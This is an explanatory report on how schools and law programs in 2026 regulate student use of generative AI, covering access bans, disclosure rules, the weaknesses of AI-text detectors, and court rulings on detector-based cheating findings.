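# Academic integrity rules for AI in 2026, from New York and Los Angeles schools to law programs

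## What academic integrity rules are, and how the 2026 changes came about

A school's academic integrity rules set out what help students may use on assessed work, what they must disclose about that help, and what happens if they break the rules. Many schools keep these rules in an honor code, a formal code of conduct on cheating and plagiarism with a procedure for violations. Until a few years ago, the rules dealt mainly with work taken from other people, such as a classmate's answer, an author's paragraph used without quotation marks, or a purchased essay. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, schools have also had to make the rules cover generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, code or other content in response to instructions.

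In 2026 the law schools at Berkeley, Chicago and Columbia issued new rules on AI, and the country's two largest school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, restricted students' access to it. Most students were already using it. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) presents a nationally representative survey in which 70% of US teenagers reported using AI for schoolwork. The RAND study *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) found that between May and December 2025, the share of students using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% among middle schoolers and from 49% to 63% among high schoolers, according to K-12 Dive. Only about one in three of these students knew of a schoolwide rule on AI use for homework.

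### Unauthorized help and other people's work

The EDU Ledger's *Why Schools Are Rolling Back AI Access* describes traditional integrity policies as based on two prohibitions, one against receiving unauthorized assistance and one against presenting someone else's work as one's own. Institutions have often applied both to AI. Under Stanford Law School's *Use of Generative AI Technology*, students may use AI to develop their own ideas but not to generate content "presented as their own work", unless their instructor has set a different policy. Columbia University treats unauthorized AI use much like unauthorized assistance or plagiarism, according to *Columbia University AI Policy*, a copy of the text published by the software vendor Trinka.

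A take-home essay shows where integrity rules are hard to apply to AI use. *ChatGPT bans evolve into 'AI literacy'* (Gecker, 2025) uses a standard high school assignment as an example, an essay on social class in *The Great Gatsby*. Many students told the reporter that their first instinct now is to ask ChatGPT for help with brainstorming. Within seconds, it gives them a list of essay ideas with supporting examples and quotations, and offers to draft the introduction. Suppose a student takes one of the ideas, accepts an outline, writes every sentence herself, and then asks for smoother wording.

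It is unclear whether the student got unauthorized help. Her teacher probably never minded a parent talking the topic over at dinner, or a spelling checker, but would have minded a classmate who handed over a finished plan. The chatbot did all of these jobs in one sitting. It is also unclear whether she passed off someone else's work, because most of the words are hers and there is no other author she could have credited. *Did Alice Do Wrong?* (2026) notes that some scholars use the term "AI-giarism" for plagiarism with the help of AI, but the term does not define how much help is too much.

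Part of the trouble is that AI help doesn't always show in the finished text. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian university policies, lists the stages at which AI can assist, from finding ideas and outlining through translation and editing to drafting whole sections, and notes that they leave different amounts and types of text behind. A thesis taken from AI may leave no wording at all, though it may be the part of the *Gatsby* essay that the teacher most wanted the student to find alone. A teacher who looks only at the prose is more likely to notice polished sentences than a borrowed thesis.

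Students do not know what counts as cheating either. One college sophomore told Gecker she wondered whether it was cheating to get help with an outline or to ask how to improve an essay she had written in her own words. Her syllabi prohibited using AI "to write essays and to form thoughts", which left her unsure. Students often avoid asking because the question might make them look like cheaters. At Carnegie Mellon University, a student who was learning English wrote an assignment in his native language and translated it with DeepL, not realizing that the tool had also altered his wording. An AI detector, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged the result.

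Many of the new rules require disclosure, a student's statement of whether and how AI played a part in the work. According to *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, a disclosure can acknowledge assistance, create an audit trail, or satisfy a condition for using the tool. It cannot replace a decision about what students may do. Where a policy already clearly prohibits substantial AI drafting, a false declaration makes the offense more serious but doesn't change the kind of offense.

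### Access, use and the form of assessment

A school can regulate access to AI tools, the use of AI on assessed work, or the form of the assessment. People call all three "bans," which makes them easy to confuse.

Access rules determine which tools students can reach on the school's own devices and networks. A school can restrict access without changing its cheating rules. Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT* reports that when ChatGPT appeared, Baltimore County's school district blocked the site on student devices but said it had not created or changed any policy because of it. The block alone did not settle whether students could use the chatbot for essays they wrote at home.

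Access controls also have gaps. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, judged it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to turn off generative AI for an entire district. One reason, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, is that Google's Gemini can appear when students run an ordinary search on a school Chromebook. Common Sense Media found that 44% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had run into a block on a school network or device, and that 59% of those had switched to a personal device. Those who switched make up about a quarter of all teenagers who use AI for schoolwork. This figure leaves out students who stopped using AI for schoolwork because of a block, so it shows that blocks are easy to get around, but not that they have no effect.

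Rules on AI use are academic integrity rules in the proper sense. They apply to assessed work wherever the student does it and whoever owns the laptop. They cover work done at home, where a network filter can't reach, but there they depend on the student's cooperation. In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu criticize schools for relying on instructions of this kind, including the popular "traffic light" schemes that sort assignments by how much AI a student may use. They call such measures discursive. Duke Kunshan University quotes the article's definition, under which a discursive measure works only through "student awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance". Corbin, Dawson and Liu propose structural changes to the assessment itself, so that its validity no longer depends on whether students obey.

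A teacher can also change the form of assessment, meaning where and how students do the work. The *Gatsby* essay can be written in the classroom, or the student can talk through the argument aloud. Both are supervised assessment, work done where a teacher can see it. The University of Texas School of Law had already moved far toward supervised assessment before 2026. *AI and Legal Education* (Chesney, 2026), a memo from the school's dean to colleagues, reported that the faculty had discussed the problem before the previous academic year and then given up nearly all take-home exams. The school instead gave many more in-class exams, using software that limits what a student's device can do.

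Chesney's case for the change is that any unsupervised exam is open to both rule-breaking and the suspicion of it, and that the suspicion does damage even if everyone is honest. Survey evidence supports at least the concern about suspicion. When Dartmouth (2026) surveyed 1,003 US college students in September, 8% admitted to pasting in AI text with little editing, while 50% thought their peers did so. Seventy percent thought AI had made take-home work unfair. Students may be underreporting their own use or overestimating their classmates', and the survey cannot separate the two, but professors who set take-home exams face the suspicion either way.

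Exam-room supervision doesn't work for seminar papers, which students spend weeks reading for, drafting and revising alone. Chesney offered no general remedy and asked the faculty for ideas. Some Texas professors now require students to document their use of AI at particular steps of the writing, and grade them partly on how well they used it. In those courses, the school is again regulating AI use, but with different rules.

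### The bans of 2022 and 2023

Big school districts first responded by regulating access. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Los Angeles Unified blocked it on all district networks and devices. Chalkbeat reported that the stated purpose was to "protect academic honesty" while the district assessed risks and benefits. New York City followed in January 2023. Its block also covered only the education department's devices and networks, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*, so students could still open the site on their own phones. Individual schools could ask for access if they planned to study the technology. Seattle and Oakland also imposed bans, while Chicago and Philadelphia did not block the chatbot.

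New York's reasons for its ban differed from those of Los Angeles. From the first week, its official case was about learning. The department's spokesperson, Jenna Lyle, cited harm to student learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the content, and added that the tool "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills". *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (Klein, 2023) later attributed the ban to concerns about cheating, which many teachers did share.

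Some teachers thought the block addressed the wrong problem. Adam Stevens, a history teacher at Brooklyn Tech, compared the alarm to earlier fears about Google and argued that the real problem was formulaic assignments. He told Chalkbeat that schools had trained students to chase points on a grading rubric, and that ChatGPT is a threat for anyone who cares only about the points at the end of the semester. He proposed giving students work worth doing, which would change assignments but not access to ChatGPT.

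Both districts began to move away from their positions within a year. Klein (2023) reports in *180 Degree Turn* that New York reversed its block in May 2023 and announced an AI Policy Lab on 4 October to guide its approach. Los Angeles superintendent Alberto Carvalho said in August 2023 that the district was looking into a more permissive policy, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

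### The order of events in 2026

Three years later both districts turned back toward restriction. By then four prominent law schools had already acted:

- 21 May: Berkeley Law announced that it would bar most student use of AI in assignments and exams from the summer. The date comes from California Courts Newsroom's *UC Berkeley Law School bans most AI use following plagiarism issues* (2026), a Friday item about a Thursday announcement. Daily Journal's *Berkeley law school adopts sweeping restrictions on student AI use* (2026) ranked the policy among the most restrictive in the country for law students.
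- 16 June: Chesney sent the Texas Law memo. Bloomberg Government's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026) presented it as a change of policy, but what the dean put to the faculty for the coming year were requests.
- 9 July: Chicago Law's plan for first-year classes without laptops or phones became news, through ABC7 Chicago's *University of Chicago Law to ban phones, laptops in classroom* (2026). The school's own statement, University of Chicago Law School's *Rethinking Legal Education in the AI Era* (2026), carries a publication date of 6 July and a revision date of 9 July.
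- 1 August: Columbia Law School put a new default policy into force in place of an interim one. A default rule applies unless the instructor sets a different one in writing.
- 2 September: New York City announced a moratorium, a temporary ban for the 2026–27 school year, on student-facing AI (AI that students use themselves) through eighth grade. Hours later Los Angeles announced a one-year block on generative AI on its devices for all students.

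The law schools acted before the school districts, so the September moratoriums did not prompt their changes. Berkeley's announcement came almost fifteen weeks before the districts acted, and Columbia's policy had been in force for a month by then.

The schools' own accounts point to slower, internal causes. Columbia gave a task force the job in the fall of 2025. Chicago had an AI committee from early 2023 and spent the year before its announcement consulting faculty, students, alumni and law firms. Chris Hoofnagle, a principal author of Berkeley's new rule, said the school had come to see its 2023 policy as "too liberal" because a model can now write a research paper "soup to nuts", as quoted in LawNext's *In Banning AI, Is Berkeley Law Shortchanging Its Students* (2026).

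The districts faced a different sort of pressure, and Mills Rodrigo credits organized parents and teachers with much of the push for tighter rules in New York and Los Angeles. In March 2026 New York proposed a stoplight system, similar to the traffic-light schemes that Corbin and colleagues criticize, which left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. Many parents objected. The chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft "missed the mark", and the September policy was much stricter. In Los Angeles the announcement came at the first meeting of a new AI committee and surprised even board members, according to Dale (2026), who attended. Mills Rodrigo notes that the vast majority of other districts remain more permissive. New York's debate took place in the same spring and summer as the law schools' announcements, but these accounts give no evidence that one influenced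 the other.

### The claim that rules have moved from catching to learning

On 4 September, two days after the moratoriums, an article in The EDU Ledger treated schools and universities as part of the same story. It argued that institutions cannot reliably catch AI-written work, so the answer for many of them is to design work that students have to do themselves. It expected the central integrity question to become "whether the student's work demonstrates what the institution intended the student to learn", with the mere use of AI mattering less. One test of this prediction is whether the rules have moved from catching AI use to making sure students learn.

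Caution is warranted because the article's examples from nursing, teacher training and computer science describe what a program may need or may reasonably do, without naming one that has done it. Concern for learning is also not new, since New York's spokesperson raised it in January 2023. If something has changed since then, it is more likely to be how schools and programs act on that concern than the concern itself.

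The two aims are also hard to distinguish in practice. Chesney's memo treats the integrity of assessment and the loss of skills as separate problems, but recommends supervision for both. An in-class exam keeps a student from handing the work to a chatbot, so she has to do the thinking herself. The exam alone doesn't show which aim the faculty had in mind. The difference is clearer in other policies, such as whether a school asks students to explain their work or lets them use AI where it helps them study.

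The broadest count so far gives the claim partial support. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, reviewed 55 policy documents, though about ten came from publishers and journals and so don't concern students. Only four prohibit AI by default. Of the 23 that take a position on AI detectors, 16 oppose them and one requires them. Ansari concludes that the evidence favors redesigning assessment over detection, provided the redesign includes some assurance that the student did the work. However, the other 32 documents take no position on detection, and a university can give up detectors because they make mistakes, without changing any assignments.

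## AI detectors and why they are weak evidence of cheating

Most of the policies in Ansari's review that take a position on AI detectors oppose them, but many teachers use them. DeJager (2026), in *84% of students use AI for homework*, cites a 2025 national survey in which 43% of public school teachers in grades 6 through 12 said they used detectors regularly and another 27% said they had tried them.

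Plagiarism software looks for wording that already exists elsewhere, as the University of Oxford explains in its guidance on Turnitin, a company that sells both plagiarism software and AI detectors. A teacher can compare the student's passage with the original and judge for herself. A chatbot writes new text, so an AI detector has no original to show her. Jonathan Bailey, a plagiarism consultant, told The College Fix that a person can verify or dismiss what a plagiarism report finds but can't do that with a detector, which he called a black box.

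### How a detector scores a text

Many early detectors measured how predictable a text is. They used a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, which estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. After "Gatsby believed in the green", a model gives "light" a high probability and "sofa" almost none. The detector takes the probability of each word the writer actually chose and combines them into a measure known as perplexity. For a text of *N* words:

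$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Chatbots favor probable words, so their text tends to have low perplexity, and the detector flags texts whose perplexity falls below a cutoff. But some people also write predictably, especially those with a small vocabulary in the language. A more recent open-source detector, Binoculars, compares the predictions of two language models instead of relying on one.

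Commercial detectors now mostly use trained classifiers. Developers collect texts that they know to be human or AI-written and train a neural network to tell them apart, without having to specify which patterns it should use. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that Pangram's makers train it in rounds, using synthetic text and the hardest examples for it to classify, while GPTZero classifies a document sentence by sentence. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes how Pangram splits a long text into segments, gives each one a probability, and then produces an overall score and label.

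Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score at which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose that an institution first set a policy cap, which is how many errors of one kind it will tolerate, and then judge detectors against it.

An AI detector's score is easy to misread. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of an essay scored "98% AI-generated". A teacher could take this as the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that resembles AI writing, and each reading would call for a quite different response. Even a correct label describes only the text, while an integrity case is about what a particular student did.

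### False positives from 2023 to 2026

The best-known evidence against detectors is a Stanford study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). It tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth graders. In the published version, the detectors wrongly labeled an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. The detectors made few mistakes on the eighth graders' essays.

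The researchers then changed the vocabulary to test whether it caused the false positives. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the false positive rate fell to about 12%, even though AI had now edited the essays. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the eighth graders' essays, the rate rose from about 5% to 57%.

DeJager and The EDU Ledger still cited the 61.3% figure in 2026, but it is a poor guide to current tools. The samples were small, and most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two groups also differed in more than their first language, since one was taking a test for university applicants and the other was in middle school.

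Newer tests of the leading commercial tools have found far fewer false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) may be the most useful for schools because it uses real essays with something at stake. The researchers ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. Three of the six admissions cycles came before applicants could realistically have used ChatGPT, and GPTZero flagged virtually nothing in those years. By 2025, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. The researchers found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or those who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores.

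However, they counted only essays that GPTZero labeled "AI written" with high confidence. A teacher who acts on a "mixed" or less confident label is using a looser standard than they tested.

Other favorable results come from texts less like student work:

- Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram alone could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Their 1,992 human passages were product and restaurant reviews, blog posts, news articles, novel excerpts and resumes, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. The commercial tools did worse on passages under 50 words, Chicago Booth reports. The choice of tool matters a great deal, since open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to a research brief on the study, BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).
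- *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. The human texts came from a public benchmark, which detector companies can also study. Zero errors in 200 is also statistically compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 1.5%.

It is still unclear whether other detectors are biased. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, concludes that error rates vary with the tool, the sample and the settings, and that students who learned English later fare worst. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares the same texts before and after editing instead of comparing different groups of writers, using 135,389 pairs of documents from a professional editing service. Some of the 13 detectors gave the edited versions lower AI scores and others gave them higher ones, and heavier editing went with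 larger changes in score. The changes were large enough to matter in practice for seven detectors. At least for those seven, a student's score depends partly on how polished her English is.

*Trusting AI to detect AI?*, which went online in March 2026, is the broadest evaluation of detectors on student work. It tested 13 commercial and open-source detectors on more than 280,000 samples of coursework, theses and engineering code. The detectors performed acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on code and short coursework. The failure on short coursework fits Chicago Booth's point about length, and it is a problem for schools, where teachers assign many more short pieces than theses.

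That paper also found a bias against science and engineering students, whose technical prose tends to be formulaic. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. Among research abstracts published between 2023 and 2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Some of the theologians may have used AI, so these aren't confirmed errors. Still, a university would struggle to correct for bias by discipline when the two papers disagree on which disciplines are flagged more.

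### Mixed drafts and paraphrasing tools

Most tests of AI detectors measure how well they separate purely human text from purely AI text. But students often hand in a mix, such as their own draft polished by a chatbot or an AI draft they have partly rewritten.

A June 2026 comparison of four tools, which The EDU Ledger cites, included such mixtures. It used 160 papers, 40 of each kind. The human papers were graduate theses from before ChatGPT, and the AI text came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. The table shows the average percentage of each paper that the tools identified as AI-written.

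| Kind of paper | Actual AI share | Turnitin | GPTZero | Copyleaks | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely AI | 100% | 0%* | 14.3% | 14.0% | 85.7% |
| Part human, part AI | 46.3% | 33.9% | 21.9% | 23.2% | 45.5% |
| Part AI, with a prompt to make it sound human | 44.8% | 35.3% | 21.2% | 23.4% | 43.6% |
| Entirely human | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |

*Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of a score for results between 0% and 20%, and the averages exclude those papers. It gave 21 of the fully AI-written papers a score of zero and the other 19 an asterisk.

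False accusations were rare here, but three of the four tools missed almost all of the fully AI-written papers, though they did better on the mixed ones. This odd result may be because the researchers produced the fully AI-written papers with GPT-4o's Deep Research mode, the most advanced available at the time. A detector can do well on the AI text its developers designed it to catch and still do poorly on the output of a newer tool.

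A smaller test of Turnitin found similar problems with essays that mix human and AI writing. *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (Luckhurst, 2026), published in Times Higher Education, reports that the researcher Lucky E. Atamhenwan submitted 81 sample essays and Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human ones. With mixed essays, it could overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use. A school that bases penalties on Turnitin's percentage could therefore punish a student who used a little AI more severely than one who used a lot.

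Karr and colleagues tested how well AI detectors work when someone tries to hide the AI text. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each of 642 published abstracts in three ways, from improving the existing prose to writing a new abstract from the article. They scored everything with two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, then ran it through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors, and scored it again.

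Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015. When Gemini had only improved the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of the abstracts from those years and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. After the AI rewrites were run through the humanizer, both tools missed at least 96% of them. A student who openly polishes her own draft with AI is therefore more likely to be flagged than one who has a chatbot write everything and then pays for a humanizer.

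The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors. The polishing prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar, and many instructors would prohibit it. A flag on such a text is arguably correct, but the score doesn't show whether the student's ideas also came from the chatbot.

Humanizers work because detectors respond to wording, which a tool can change without changing the argument. In Karr's data, texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher AI scores, and the humanized versions used less of both. The researchers don't know exactly how the commercial humanizer works. Asking a chatbot to sound human appears less effective, since such a prompt barely changed the scores in the June comparison. Students can also edit the text by hand. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* found that a mix of human and AI editing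 let up to 88% of AI-generated content escape detection. An earlier study of 14 tools, cited by DeJager, found that detectors missed about 20% of unaltered AI texts, 52% after manual editing and 71% after machine paraphrasing.

Turnitin updated its software in 2025 to recognize the changes that leading humanizers make (Kelly, 2025, *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools*), and Pangram has trained a model on humanized text. Karr and colleagues didn't test Turnitin, and they tested only one humanizer, so others may be easier to catch. But they used a recent version of Pangram, and it still missed nearly all the humanized text.

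Detectors also disagree with each other. The newspaper study ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-written and 500 that it had labeled human, leaving out the doubtful ones. GPTZero labeled 108 of the 500 AI-labeled articles human. An accused student who tries several detectors has a fair chance of finding one that labels her work human.

### How many flags are false

The share of flagged students who are innocent depends partly on how many essays are AI-written, so a false positive rate of 2% doesn't mean that 2% of flagged students are innocent.

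The share of a detector's flags that are false depends on how many of the essays it checks are AI-written. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. If 200 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it correctly flags 160 and wrongly flags 16, so 9% of its flags are false. If only 50 are AI-written, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 19, so 32% of its flags are false and almost one in three accused students is innocent.

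In general, if *p* is the share of AI-written essays, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are false} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + d\,p}$$

The table below varies the assumptions to show which matter most. The third row uses the 0.5% cap from Jabarian and Imas. The last row assumes that every student who used AI also used a humanizer, so the detector catches only 4% of their essays, roughly as in Karr's tests.

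| AI-written essays | Share caught | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 2% | 160 | 16 | 9% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 32% |
| 5% | 80% | 0.5% | 40 | about 5 | 11% |
| 20% | 4% | 2% | 8 | 16 | 67% |

A better detector helps a lot, but evasion can undo the gain even if the false positive rate stays the same. In the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Pangram's developers measured a false positive rate of 9.24% for a competitor, Originality. They noted that where the large majority of texts are human-written, humans will have written most of the texts it flags.

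A teacher doesn't know *p*, the share of papers written with AI, for her own class. Few students in Dartmouth's survey admitted to pasting in AI text, while GPTZero flagged a majority of applicants in the admissions study. She also can't assume that errors are spread evenly across students, because a detector may repeatedly flag a student whose natural style resembles AI writing.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, turns this into a mathematical argument. An assessor usually doesn't know how an individual student writes, so one detector has to serve everyone. Suppose that we could measure how far a student's range of possible texts differs from a chatbot's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Mathematicians call this measure total variation distance, or TV. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of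 texts. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, which puts a floor under the student's false positive rate:

$$\text{false positive rate} \;\geq\; \text{share of AI texts caught} - \text{TV}$$

If a detector catches 80% of AI texts and a student's distance from the chatbot is 0.7, it will falsely flag her work at least 10% of the time. Garland argues that better engineering can't remove this limit for a detector that sees only one finished text. That is correct, but it doesn't establish how much students' writing overlaps with the chatbot's. If the distance is 0.8 or more, the minimum false-flag rate in this example is zero. GPTZero's near-zero false-flag rate on admissions essays from before ChatGPT suggests that the overlap is small for most writers of full-length essays. It may be larger for short answers, where a writer has less room to be distinctive.

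### Drafting history

A teacher can also ask to see a document's editing history, which Google Docs records and browser extensions such as Draftback can replay. In *AI Has Done Far More Harm Than Good in My Classroom*, Boulanger (2025) explains that the syllabi for her English classes required students to give her access to this history. Students who used AI typically pasted in a large block of text, which was easy to spot.

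In the spring of 2025, her students worked this out and began retyping the chatbot's answers by hand. This left an edit history, but it usually showed a single sitting of 15 to 30 minutes without significant revision. Boulanger was sure that no one writes like that, but she didn't think it was quite enough to hold a student accountable. An honest student who drafts on paper and then types up a clean copy would leave much the same record, and a more patient cheater could add pauses and a few changes.

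Karr and colleagues nevertheless want any detector flag considered alongside drafting history, disclosed AI use, and the author's own explanation of the work. Drafting history is probably more useful for clearing students than for convicting them, since hours of false starts and reorganized paragraphs are tedious to fake. But even a genuine history records only the writing, so it won't show whether the thesis of a *Gatsby* essay came from a chatbot on the student's phone.

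Boulanger decided to return largely to pencil and paper and have students do most of their writing in class. She didn't want to spend more time or damage more relationships working out who had written what.

### Court decisions

The clearest American ruling on a cheating finding that relied on a detector involves Adelphi University in New York. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, submitted a world history essay he had worked on with a tutor from the university's support program. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. Turnitin had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. Oelze also wrote that it lacked the voice he associated with Newby or any college student, according to Newsday. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that had classified the essay as human-written. The university upheld the finding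 and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. A second violation could have led to expulsion. His family sued, which his mother said cost six figures.

On 28 January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. The decision, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, calls the violation and the denial of his appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason". She gave several grounds:

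- After the university had ruled, Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and encouraged him to contest the finding. In Marber's view, this at least weakened the original charge.
- The university's code of conduct promised an adviser of the student's choice, and Newby didn't get one.
- The integrity officer failed to consider the two contrary detector results.
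- The same officer made the initial decision and ruled on the appeal, which left the right to appeal without much meaning.

The court did not find that Orion Newby wrote his essay without AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that it did. New York courts ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules, and Marber did not rule on who wrote the essay or on Turnitin's reliability, which Adelphi had defended in its filings. If anything, she treated detector results, including those in Newby's favor, as evidence the university had to weigh. New York's Supreme Court is a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow the ruling.

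Unfair procedure is a problem in Britain too. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) describes a July 2025 case before the OIA, the body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales. Turnitin had flagged an international student's work, and the university didn't show the student the evidence before the oral examination. HEPI says British universities frequently base misconduct proceedings solely on detection scores, although Turnitin's chief product officer has said they should not.

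Other cases have depended on evidence that people can check. A Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis, citing fabricated references, according to Ali's *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* (October 2026). An invented source is much stronger evidence than a detector score because anyone can check whether the source exists. But it doesn't settle every case. In the summer of 2026, the Dutch Council of State cleared one student of fraud even though the thesis contained AI hallucinations, while two other students lost their cases, according to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026). In the United States, a University of Michigan student has sued over discipline for unauthorized AI use but is not allowed to do so anonymously, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful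 Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026).

### The case for keeping detection

Some educators accept that detectors make mistakes but still think schools need them, because an unenforceable rule mainly penalizes the students who obey it. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it is usually difficult to say with enough certainty that someone used AI. But he thought it would be "very counterproductive" to do nothing and let students conclude that AI can earn them a perfect grade average.

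Readers can still suspect AI use without a detector. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied did not screen essays with software or systematically look for violations. Applicants with AI-written essays were still less likely to be admitted than otherwise similar applicants, by about 3.5 percentage points for the typical AI user. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain some of this. But in an experiment, admissions officers also gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers accounted for quality. Nobody told the applicants what readers suspected, so they could not respond.

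The officers' suspicions were only moderately accurate. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have identified the AI essay about 70% of the time. The experiment used GPTZero's labels as the answer key, so it can't show on its own that software beats people, and *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* found that heavy users of AI are good at recognizing it. Still, a typical teacher's judgment is no safer than a good detector, and a school that bans detectors but lets teachers act on hunches may treat students less fairly than before.

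This is a good argument for using a detector to decide which essays deserve a second look, but a much weaker one for punishing students based on a score. The rule still requires proof from another source, such as an invented citation or a student who can't explain her own argument. If the aim is deterrence, detectors also catch the wrong students, because those most determined to cheat are the most likely to use a humanizer.

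Guidance differs on whether to use AI detectors. Karr and Garland would allow a score as one piece of evidence among several, while Oxford's guidance is that detectors should not inform academic decisions at all. Several American states and districts discourage using detectors, but New York City has promised its schools "detection mechanisms". In October, Luckhurst (2026) reported in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* that Newcastle and Westminster had joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their contracts with Turnitin. Those contracts also cover ordinary plagiarism checking, and the concerns extend to how well the whole service is adapting to AI.

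## New York City's classroom ban and its separate cheating rule

New York City's AI policy for the 2026–27 school year governs the software that schools give to students and contains no rule on cheating. The city instead relies on an older position that a student who cheats with AI has committed plagiarism. That position did not change when the classroom policy went from a fairly permissive draft to a moratorium in less than six months.

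### The March draft

The city lifted its first ban on ChatGPT in 2023 without replacing it with detailed rules. Under the previous mayor, schools had only a framework calling for responsible use, which Gothamist's *NYC teachers seeing spike in students cheating anxiously await AI policy* described as vague.

On 24 March 2026 the current chancellor, Kamar Samuels, released draft guidance and invited comments until 8 May. It sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green. BK Reader's *NYC Sets Limits on AI Use For Teachers* printed the lists, which in shortened form were:

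- **Red (prohibited):** grading, decisions about discipline, placement or graduation, writing special education plans, monitoring behavior, counseling, and training AI models on student data.
- **Yellow (careful judgment):** finding patterns in student data, translating critical messages, adapting materials for students with disabilities or those learning English, and student use of AI.
- **Green (encouraged):** lesson ideas, drafts of messages to families, scheduling, routine translation and staff training.

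Nearly all the entries concerned staff. Students could use AI for "research, exploration, and creative projects" if they had a teacher's guidance, evaluated the output critically and worked in a context suited to their age. The students, parents and educators who spoke to Epicenter NYC were mostly frustrated that there was so little about students.

At a media roundtable on 2 April, the school system's chief academic officer, Miatheresa Pate, addressed some of what the rules left unclear. She said students could use AI to brainstorm topics, get feedback on drafts, ask about difficult concepts and work out the structure of a piece of writing, but that it "shouldn't create for them without their critical thinking". By that standard, the student with the *Gatsby* essay could have asked ChatGPT for ideas and for comments on her draft. It is less clear whether she could have accepted a finished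 outline, because working out the structure of an essay is also a good part of the thinking.

The draft's passage on academic integrity didn't help with such cases. New York City Public Schools (2026) announced that the guidance "includes policies on academic integrity", but the draft contained only a promise to write them. Remapping Debate's *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the draft, quotes the passage as saying that the school system was "developing guidance on assessment design and academic honesty in an AI-enabled environment". That guidance would draw on existing academic policies and research. The draft's passage on cognitive offloading (letting a tool do one's thinking) also contained a promise of later guidance.

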